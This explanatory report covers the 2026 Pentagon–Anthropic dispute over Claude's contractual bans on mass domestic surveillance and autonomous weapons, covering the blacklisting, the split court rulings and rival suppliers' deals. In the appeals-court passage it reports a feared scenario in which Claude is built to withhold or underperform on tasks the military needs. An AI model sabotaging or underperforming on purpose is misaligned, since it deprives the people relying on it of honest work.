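In 2026 the Pentagon, Anthropic's most powerful customer, tried to make the company drop a safety norm. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the dispute began. The Pentagon had been using a government version of Claude since March 2025, under terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

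The terms caused no recorded trouble at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, so the Pentagon had already weakened the company's rules considerably before the dispute became public. Anthropic kept the last two because it thought that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the people who wrote existing laws had not foreseen what AI could do with information about Americans.

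On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety policy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use an emergency law to compel it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

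More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. It had given up its pause commitment that same week because rivals might not pause, yet it kept these two restrictions even after rivals showed they would accept the Pentagon's terms. One likely reason is that keeping them did not require it to stop developing models. They were also narrow and already in force, so it could not give them up quietly.

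The government had used two different laws, and the courts disagreed about them:

| | Military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Decision | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Main reason | The government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon could reasonably treat the company as a risk |

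In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models. Anthropic can't alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the Pentagon has installed it, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model first. Lin also noted that a Pentagon official had told Anthropic they were "very close" to a deal the day after Hegseth signed the designation. She ordered the Pentagon to stop punishing Anthropic but did not require it to buy from the company.

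The judges in Washington gave more weight to what Anthropic might do before delivery. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company might design Claude not to perform tasks the military considered necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). They also rejected the retaliation claim (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

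On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

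Whatever the courts decide, the Pentagon has found other suppliers. On 1 May it announced agreements with seven companies to use their AI on classified networks: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and the startup Reflection (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). The Miami Herald reported that, according to the Defense Department, the companies accepted "any lawful use". Anthropic's restrictions have therefore survived in its own contracts but protect very few people, because the military can use another company's model. A customer that wants a norm dropped needs only one capable supplier to agree, so a customer that wants to preserve the norm across the industry has to persuade every supplier to keep it.

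The other suppliers' terms differ. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes Google's contract as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* reports that one of the seven companies said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, even though their companies stood to gain the work it had lost.
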